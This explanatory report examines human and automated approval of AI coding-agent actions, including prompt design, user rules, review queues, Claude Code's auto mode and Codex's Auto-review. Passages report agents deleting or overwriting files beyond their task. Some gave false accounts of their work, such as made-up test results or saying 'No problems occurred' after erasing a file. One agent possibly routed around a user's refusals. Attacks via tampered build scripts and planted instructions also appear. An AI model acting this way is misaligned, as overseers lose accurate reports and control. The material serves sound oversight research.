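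Measuring a group's average detection rate takes fewer planted prompts per person than training does. Becker and colleagues added one planted picture for every five real ones. For a developer who answers 100 prompts a day at 15 seconds each, that rate would mean 20 extra prompts and five more minutes of work. A vendor that only wanted to measure could plant one prompt for each of 1,000 users and know their average detection rate to within about three percentage points. Measuring one person's rate to within ten points would take about 100 planted prompts. If the vendor planted one for every 100 real prompts, that person would have to answer about 10,000 real prompts first.

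Recording how long people look at each prompt would help to explain why they approve planted commands. Someone who approves one in half a second has hardly read it, which suggests habituation or a belief that the prompts are meaningless, and showing fewer prompts should help. If a person studies the command for ten seconds and still approves it, they have missed the danger and may need a prompt that is easier to judge.

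## What the prompt shows and what it asks the user to judge

A developer can read every word of a permission prompt and still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, an agent had done damage, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. The others described a demonstrated attack or a flaw that had caused no known harm.

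User review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. But they suggest that asking less often is only part of the remedy. With fewer prompts, some of the 80 users might keep approval switched on, but the prompts could still leave out what a command would do to their files.

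### Commands that hide their effects

One report concerns the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code is in setup.py. The prompt doesn't show that code, so a developer who approves the command approves everything in the file without seeing it there, including any code that deletes a folder or uploads a password.

The hidden code may come from outside the project. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs "cargo build", the standard command for compiling a program written in Rust. If an attacker has tampered with one of the outside packages the program uses, the command also runs the attacker's script. That script could read the developer's SSH key, a file that gives access to servers, while the prompt shows only "cargo build".

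Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for both words. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files. A user who wanted one word changed could easily have given lasting approval to a general editing tool.

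In the online shop example, the command that adds the phone number column might read the database's address from a settings file. Nothing on the screen would then show whether the command was about to change the live database or the test copy. Looking at the prompt for a minute instead of fifteen seconds wouldn't help. The developer would have to open the settings file, which would make the review take longer, or already know what was in it.

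### What practitioners look for

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide on permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August, then used their answers to write a survey that 115 people completed. Only the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission were given the permission questions. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

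Almost half of respondents (48%) said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skim and 21% approve by default. Many rely on one detail, with 32% checking which file the request names and 25% looking mainly at the command or title. This works for a request to delete a named file but not for "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what the script will do.

Among respondents, 77% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The survey by Wu and colleagues found that developers working on high-stakes systems did not review more closely than other developers, but both results can be true. A developer of hospital software might read deletions more carefully than other requests and still approve too many of both. Both surveys rely on people's own descriptions of how careful they are.

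The people interviewed cared about the type of action and also wanted to know whether they could undo it. One was wary of deletions and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation when it can't.

The file-damage reports support this idea. Among the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. A request to delete a file can look identical in all three situations. From the label, the user would learn something about L, the loss at stake in the review condition. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a fifteen-second check costing $0.25 isn't worthwhile when undoing the damage costs $20, because the expected loss is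 only two cents. The check can be worthwhile when the damage is permanent and costs $2,000, because the expected loss is then $2.

Salerno and colleagues based this recommendation on what people told them and did not test a prompt that follows it. Wrongly labeling an action "reversible" could do harm, since people would presumably be less careful when they saw the label. Some losses also can't be undone. For example, restoring a file doesn't help if the agent has already sent its contents to someone else.

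### Making people look at the decisive detail

Even when the prompt contains the detail that matters, people may skip it. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways to prevent this. In the first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were evaluating online games reached a site that seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in. The installation dialog listed the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

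With an ordinary dialog, 63% of people installed the software from the real publisher and 61% installed it from the fake one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. When the dialog highlighted the name and made people move the mouse across it before they could install, 67% installed from the real publisher and 32% from the fake one. When people had to retype the name, the figures were 60% and 32%.

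Retyping also showed that attention isn't always enough. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 had read the name, since they could later pick it out of a list. In pilot tests, people who read the name and carried on often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A second experiment, with 573 people, used a request for extra permissions. Lengthening a forced delay from five seconds to ten reduced approval of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approval of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The longer wait seems to have discouraged people from approving either request without helping them tell the two apart.

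The third experiment tested the effect of repetition by having people answer the same dialog again and again, for about two and a half minutes in most versions. Then a line of text that had not mattered before changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

| What the dialog did | Noticed the change at once | Typical time per dialog after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14% | 1 second |
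| Showed the text in yellow on black | 15% | 1 second |
| Moved a highlight to the text and imposed a wait | 59% | 7 seconds |
| Moved a highlight, then revealed the text gradually | 56% | 7 seconds |
| Required moving the mouse across the text | 58% | 5 seconds |
| Moved a highlight, then required the mouse movement | 44% | 4 seconds |
| Required retyping the text | 74% | 16 seconds |

The yellow text made no real difference here, although it had worked fairly well in the first experiment, where each person saw it once. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated this experiment a year later in *Harder to Ignore?* and varied the amount of repetition. Without any special design, the share of people who noticed the change fell to a third with more repetition. Repetition had no such effect in the two designs that made people interact with the text itself.

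At $60 an hour, the mouse movement adds about 6 cents of the user's time to each prompt, and retyping adds about 25 cents. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend an extra six minutes on the mouse movement or 25 minutes on retyping. If people caught harmful commands at the rates in the table, the mouse movement would be worth adding when the expected loss per action exceeds about 14 cents, and retyping would be worth the further time only above about $1.20. The database prompt, with an expected loss of $2.00, would justify retyping, while a prompt to run the tests would probably justify neither. The real rates could be quite different, because participants were noticing a chance to leave early rather than a danger.

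Whoever designs an agent's approval prompt also has to decide which detail people should look at. In an installation dialog the obvious choice is the publisher, but a shell command may have several candidates or none. Making a developer retype "python3 setup.py" would take 16 seconds and tell them nothing new. The shop's developer would learn more from the same effort if the product first looked up the database's address, then made them move the mouse across the words "live customer database".

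### A single action or a whole plan

Vendors also choose how much the user judges at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of that gap could exist simply because a plan gives users more to object to.

Suppose a plan contains n separate choices, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance that they object to at least one, and so reject the plan, is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or 26% for ten choices and 39% for sixteen. A plan for the phone number field could easily contain sixteen, from the format of the numbers to which files the agent will edit. Real choices aren't independent or equally contentious, so this is only an illustration. A vendor could find out whether people read plans more closely than prompts by planting the same harmful step in some of each and comparing how often people catch it.

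Refusing a single command, unlike rejecting a plan, doesn't reject the agent's approach, so the agent can still pursue the same end another way. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

Salerno and colleagues want products to offer both kinds of refusal. A user could then forbid the agent from reading one password file, or forbid anything that requires the password. With only a "deny" button, the user may have to refuse the same idea several times in different forms, which takes more attention.

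### Rules that people write for themselves

A standing rule covers even more than a plan because it applies to tasks the user hasn't thought of yet. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules help people without a software background. In August 2026, the study had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands.

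The assistant took the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

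| | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but also let more overreach through. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules group and the group with the model was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

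People chose "ask", which left the decision for later, for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of their rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules stopped the remaining 31. About nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead therefore had a person's explicit approval.

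For actions involving private information, "never" would have been a better choice than "ask", which 23 of the 35 people chose. Both of those actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, though people couldn't have known this when they set the rule. In the other categories, the group's "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more when asked. They were more permissive about all seven actions. For example, 74% of those asked about private messages said yes, compared with 35% of the people who judged every action. Part of the difference may be that anyone cautious enough to choose "never" didn't get a prompt. That can't explain the whole gap, though, because 60% of all overreach actions in the rules group went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each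 action. People might have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the worst requests, though Yan's data isn't enough to confirm that.

Yan also added people to the rules group after the random assignment, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people from the original random sample, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

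The rules saved little time over one day. People who wrote them spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything, but writing the rules took about another 31 seconds. The remaining 13-second difference could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow when people keep the same rules for longer.

An action can overreach without causing harm, which limits what we can conclude about safety from the experiment. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people who judged every action allowed it. Some may have wanted the call. Other approvals went against people's earlier preferences. In 24 of the 56 cases where people in the rules group had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, they still approved it. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details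 or clicked without much thought.

People in all three groups reported similar levels of control, so a vendor that relied on satisfaction surveys would not have noticed the weaker protection. Yan suggests showing users, before they choose an "ask" rule, how often it would interrupt them. Products could also suggest narrower rules based on past answers, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn, however, that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A rule based on them could make a careless habit permanent, much like the very broad rules many Claude Code users have already written.

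### Why Yan's participants refused more than Anthropic's testers

The people in Yan's experiment who judged every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both groups answered permission prompts, but their tasks were quite different.

Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved. Anyone can judge "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and sometimes requires looking at other files. Yan's participants also had no other task. They were told that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and they spent about eight seconds on each one. The testers, by contrast, believed they were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their coding.

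Overreach was also common in Yan's experiment, making up seven of the 18 actions, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People find targets more easily when there are many of them. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, including whether it should buy unrequested extras or read private messages. Those questions probably made them watch for the actions they were then shown.

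Eighteen prompts leave less time for habituation than the dozens some testers answered, but this probably explains little of the gap, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. A more important difference is that someone could refuse the lounge pass to avoid spending $25, without recognising any danger.

Yan's participants who judged each action let 94% of the necessary ones through, so they were not simply refusing everything. This is better evidence of judgement than a high refusal rate alone. It suggests that people can separate wanted from unwanted actions when they understand the description and have time to think. The experiment doesn't show how much the plain wording contributed, though that is the part a vendor could most easily copy.

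### Finished work and the agent's account of it

If users can't predict what a command will do, another option is to let it run where its effects can be undone, then show them what it did. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the real files. After each command, it shows the agent what changed so the agent can undo its mistakes. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the result.

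Reading a secret file can't be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user beforehand. In the "cargo build" example, the build itself would trigger no prompt, but the attacker's script would trigger one when it tried to read the SSH key, and the developer could judge that request at a glance.

Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so it was up to the user to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it, and users had fewer interruptions. But YoloFS only covers files, so the command that changes the shop's live database over the network would still need a check before it runs.

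Leaving all review to the end can also waste work, because one early mistake may spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't show whether they caught more mistakes that way.

Reviewers of finished work often depend on what the agent tells them about it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% said they check the agent's changes themselves and 67% said they look at its reasoning, logs or record of steps. But 42% sometimes skim or skip the reasoning because of limited time, tiredness or too much information. Nearly two-thirds had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

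The file-damage reports give users reason for doubt. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Agents are presumably more reliable when the work goes well, but reviewers most need accurate reports when something has gone wrong.

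An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In the online shop, an agent that couldn't find the test database might skip the tests and report that the phone number field was finished. A developer who read only that summary would have no reason to ask about the tests. A log of every command, recorded by the software that runs them, not the model, would show that no test had run. In the survey, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of this kind, though someone would still have to read it.

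## How waiting for approval slows the work

Reviewing an action may take only seconds, but the agent is idle until someone answers. The reviewer often has to interrupt other work, and if they supervise several agents, requests also queue behind one another. Shortening one of these delays can lengthen another. For example, an alert on a developer's phone lets the agent resume sooner but interrupts the developer more.

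### The agent's idle time

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 20 times per hour of work. If the developer answers each request after five minutes, the waits add up to 100 minutes, and an hour of work takes two hours and 40 minutes. A developer who stays at the screen and answers within 15 seconds adds only five minutes. Both may spend the same time studying each command, with nearly all the difference coming from how long they take to notice the request and turn to it.

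Apart from any charge for an expired cache, those 100 minutes matter mainly when someone is waiting for the result or the agent was meant to work overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The agent was in auto mode, which according to the article lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions. In Manual mode, one approval prompt at 10:05 could have left it idle until morning.

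### Several agents and one reviewer

Developers can use the waiting time by running more agents. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open at once. If four agents each send 20 requests an hour and each decision takes 15 seconds, the reviewer spends 20 minutes of every hour on decisions, and with twelve agents would spend the whole hour on them.

Queues form well before that point, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a request and its answer:

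**wait = s / (1 − u)**

Here s is the average time per decision and u is the share of each hour the reviewer spends on decisions. If decisions average 15 seconds, the wait, including the decision itself, is 22.5 seconds when the reviewer is busy a third of the time, 60 seconds at three-quarters and 150 seconds at 90%.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that one always-available reviewer answers them in order, and that decision times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every decision took exactly 15 seconds, the wait when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time would be 82.5 seconds instead of 150.

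The formula's least realistic assumption for agents is that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. A halted agent can't send another request, so the queue partly limits itself. The last column of this table allows for that and keeps the other assumptions:

| Agents | Share of the reviewer's hour needed if no agent ever waited | Wait by the simple formula | Wait when halted agents send no new requests |
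|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 22.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 9 | 75% | 60 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | 45 seconds |

If the twelve agents wait 45 seconds for each approval, each spends a fifth of its time waiting, so together they do the work of fewer than ten. The reviewer makes about 190 decisions an hour and can do little else.

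Queues also increase the delay that careful reading causes. If the reviewer of four agents spends 30 seconds on each decision instead of 15, the wait rises from 22.5 seconds to 90 by the simple formula, or from 19 to 46 if halted agents send no new requests. The wait more than doubles in both cases because each request also waits for the longer decisions ahead of it. Someone who runs many agents therefore has a stronger reason to skim than someone who runs one.

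### Breaking off to answer

These calculations leave out the effect on the reviewer's own work. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruption. A "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes during the other two sets, asking about personnel matters in one and unrelated topics in the other.

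People finished the emails faster when they were interrupted. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, the interrupted sets took 20.3 and 20.6 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes for the undisturbed one. People made no more errors when interrupted, though they wrote slightly less. But they reported more frustration and effort, and their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Related questions, about personnel matters, disrupted the work as much as unrelated ones, so a prompt about a developer's current project may disrupt the work as much as one about something else. Each set lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up that pace all day.

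Interruptions seemed to slow people more in a study of ordinary office work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After an email alert, people took an average of 4 minutes 59 seconds to switch to their email, almost the same delay as in the idle example. They responded to 41% of the alerts within 15 seconds and took about seven and a half minutes to respond to the rest. After switching, they stayed away from their work for an average of nine and a half minutes, then needed about 16 more to get fully back into it.

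Some of those 25 minutes went to useful work, because people read other messages and opened other programs while they were away. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, and the times varied widely, so we can't tell from it how much time each alert wasted. It does show that people who respond within seconds don't necessarily return to their work quickly. The students in the laboratory may have lost so little time because they had only their emails to go back to.

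Even a short delay in resuming work can cost more than the check itself. If the developer in the database example needs another 45 seconds to pick up their previous task, the total cost rises from $0.25 to $1.00, which is as much as the check is expected to save.

Iqbal and Horvitz found that after an interruption, people returned sooner to a window that stayed at least three-quarters visible than to one that was mostly covered. An approval prompt that opens beside the developer's work might therefore cause less delay than one that opens on top of it.

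### Saving requests for later

A product could also hold requests and deliver several together. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of this approach with the phone notifications of 237 people in India. For two weeks, each person received notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day or not at all.

Of the notification schedules Fitz and colleagues tested, three deliveries a day worked best. On seven-point scales, people on that schedule rated their productivity at 4.9, compared with 4.4 for people with ordinary notifications, and their stress at 2.4, compared with 2.8. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often. They worried more about missing something, but their anxiety was not detectably higher. Hourly delivery made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear benefit,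 and people who got no notifications were more anxious than those with ordinary ones. All of these results except the phone unlocking are self-reported, and they leave out the 31% of participants who didn't complete enough of the daily surveys.

Answering permission prompts in batches would nearly stop an agent that has to wait for each answer. If it asks every three minutes and gets answers three times a day, it does about nine minutes of work a day. With hourly answers, it would work for three minutes in each hour. Batching makes sense only when the agent can do something else while it waits, or finish the job and submit all of it for review. Even then, a reviewer who gets 50 similar decisions at once may start approving them out of habit.

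### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Batching holds questions until a set time, regardless of what they are about. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program, LookOut, that weighed each interruption separately. LookOut used the text of the email a user had open to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking the user, and going ahead. Under this rule, a system should interrupt only when the expected gain from asking outweighs the disruption.

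Suppose the online shop's agent notices an outdated software package and isn't sure whether the developer wants it upgraded. Undoing an unwanted upgrade costs $10, skipping a wanted one costs $2 in later work, and asking costs $0.50 of the developer's time. If p is the probability that the developer wants the upgrade, skipping it has an expected cost of 2p dollars and making it has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p) dollars. The agent should therefore skip the upgrade when p is below 25%, ask when p is between 25% and 95%, and upgrade when p is above 95%.

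If the developer is concentrating on something else, a question might cost $1.50. The agent should then ask only when p is between 75% and 85%. It asks fewer questions, but it skips more upgrades the developer would have wanted and makes some with up to a 15% chance of being unwanted, compared with 5% before.

LookOut's actions opened windows on the screen, so an unwanted action also interrupted the user, and Horvitz made it require a higher probability before acting when the user was deep in another task. A coding agent, by contrast, can run a command without the developer noticing, so only asking interrupts the developer. The rule also needs a good estimate of p, because an agent that is wrongly confident about what its user wants will not ask.

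LookOut also learned how long people usually spent reading a message of a given length before turning to their calendar, and it waited that long before making its offer. A coding agent could similarly hold non-urgent questions until the developer finishes typing or switches windows.

### If nobody answers

When a user ignored LookOut's question, it apologised and disappeared without scheduling anything. It waited longer when it thought the user probably wanted the help. Agent products treat silence in different ways:

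| Design | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Prompt in the terminal, with or without a sound or desktop alert | The agent waits |
| Approval by phone or chat | The agent waits, unless whoever built the connection set a time limit |
| Shared queue or mailbox with no time limit | The agent waits indefinitely |
| Shared queue or mailbox with a time limit | The request goes to someone else, or the system refuses it |
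| Pull request from the coding agent Devin | Devin closes it after seven days without activity |
| Auto mode, with the user watching | The agent goes ahead with whatever the automated reviewer approves |

A terminal alert helps only if the developer is close enough to see or hear it, while phone and chat approvals can reach people away from their desks. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack, a workplace chat service. If an agent made 20 requests an hour and each answer took five minutes, the automatic approvals would cut the total wait from 100 minutes to ten. But a chat message may show too little to judge the action. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences where the reviewer can open them. For approvals by email, it suggests links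 that soon expire, so a reviewer who answers late could lose access to the information needed to judge the request.

Approval depends less on one person when requests go to a shared inbox. AWS Step Functions, a service that runs multi-step processes, pauses the process and sends the request to a queue, a mailbox or an approval program. Any authorised colleague can then answer, though each may assume that someone else will. AWS lists approvals without a time limit as a common mistake because the agent stalls when reviewers are away. If nobody answers within the limit, AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager, or defaulting to a safe outcome, which usually means blocking the action.

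A badly implemented wait can also end the session. AWS's AgentCore shuts a session down after 15 minutes if the program waiting for the reviewer stops responding to health checks. If the reviewer then approves after 20 minutes, the agent is no longer running to receive the approval.

Devin closes pull requests that stay inactive, so getting no response has the same effect as being rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, found 37 pull requests that Devin had closed with its standard inactivity message. No person had written anything in 26 of them. Closing inactive pull requests keeps old proposals from piling up, but it also discards work that people may never have looked at.

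Letting the agent go ahead after a time limit would save the most agent time, but it would treat a reviewer's absence as approval. That could be reasonable for a change the user can easily undo. But the command that alters the shop's live database would run without review when nobody is there to notice the damage. Refusing only that command and letting the agent continue with the web form would lose much less time than halting everything.

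### How long agent-written code waits

The best data on waiting come from pull requests, which take much longer to merge when someone reviews the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests created in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of those that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. The median was 2.2 hours for merged pull requests with at least one review or comment, though some of those comments came from bots.

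A short average wait can mean that many changes skipped review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reported that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed about ten times faster than people's, and questioned how closely anyone had examined them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every quarter it studied, with little change over time, but the overall difference was negligible.

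Waits also depend heavily on the project. Russo attributes about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stay open to differences between projects, after accounting for the agent and the change. Rejected fixes also stayed open longer than accepted ones in *Merged, Not Measured*, with a median of 24.3 hours compared with 1.2 hours.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

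The queue grew and then partly cleared. Among pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and had fallen to about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues found that the company caught up by sending fewer changes through human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

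He and colleagues found that agent-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge, after accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change. The company chose which pull requests to label as AI-written, so unmeasured differences in difficulty could explain part of the difference.

Reports from other companies also describe growing queues. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) write that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and lines per change by 105.9%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. In those figures, teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review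 times.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI for reviewing. Its results don't support the idea that AI tools remove the difficulty of handling more reviews. Interviews suggested that people may turn to the tools because they already have too much to review, which would hide some of the tools' benefit.

### Whether reviews became shorter

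None of these studies measured reading time directly. Most measured how long a pull request stayed open, which includes nights, meetings and other people's reviews. The number of comments is a rough substitute for reading time, since someone can read a change carefully and leave no comments.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the words in them from 18.6 to 13.5. Approvals became more common. Yu and colleagues think people let pull requests wait in a longer queue and then inspected them less. Better code from the agents could also explain fewer comments and more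 approvals, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to do only a fairly fixed amount of detailed review, and they approved most of the extra pull requests without comment. Agent-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so reviewers weren't singling them out for less scrutiny. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise, though that measure misses many faults.

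*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI research projects, where human comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by about half since early 2024. The rate fell for pull requests both with and without signs of AI use. If pull requests are also getting longer, the rate would fall even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each one as before.

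Other data suggest the opposite. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in public projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's own pull requests, about 14%. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets independent review more often than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author.

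## Replacing the user's approval with an automated reviewer

When people can't keep up with an agent's approval requests, a second model can answer for them. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review do this for single actions, and a system at Meta does it for finished code. An automated reviewer takes none of the user's time and doesn't tire. But it makes its own mistakes, and it determines which cases a person still reviews.

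### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Both products review only some of the agent's actions. In auto mode, Claude Code can, without any check, read files, edit files inside the project folder and take actions allowed by the user's narrower standing rules. Anthropic exempts the edits because developers can inspect them later through version control. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex runs anything its sandbox permits without review and sends only requests to go beyond the sandbox to the automated reviewer.

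| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents, file changes outside the project | Requests for network access, edits outside permitted folders, some app actions, browser visits to a new site |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools |
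| When refusals bring the user back | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews |

In the online shop example, Claude Code's reviewer would check the command that alters the database but not the changes to the web form.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also withholds file contents and command output because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But if the database command takes its address from a settings file, the reviewer can't tell the live database from the test copy any better than the user can. Codex's reviewer can read the file, though OpenAI notes that it rarely makes such checks.

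Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of risky actions missed in real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to avoid needlessly blocking ordinary actions.

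When either reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After too many refusals, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or ends the run if it can't ask anyone, while Codex stops the agent's turn. A Codex user can override a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

Some decisions still go to the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode, including deleting critical folders and anything covered by an "ask" rule. The shop's developer could write an "ask" rule for the database command and leave everything else to auto mode.

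### OpenAI's count of 10,000 actions

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The automated reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
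| The reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for 720 of these actions. At 15 seconds each, answering all 720 requests would take three hours, while answering three requests takes 45 seconds.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, or whether the seven refused ones were. In a sample of user-approved requests from March, the automated reviewer refused 0.9%, about the same share as in the snapshot. Some of those refusals may have caught users' mistakes, but others were probably false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, and the reviewer refused 90% of harmful requests and 0.9% of harmless ones, only about one refusal in 11 would involve a harmful action.

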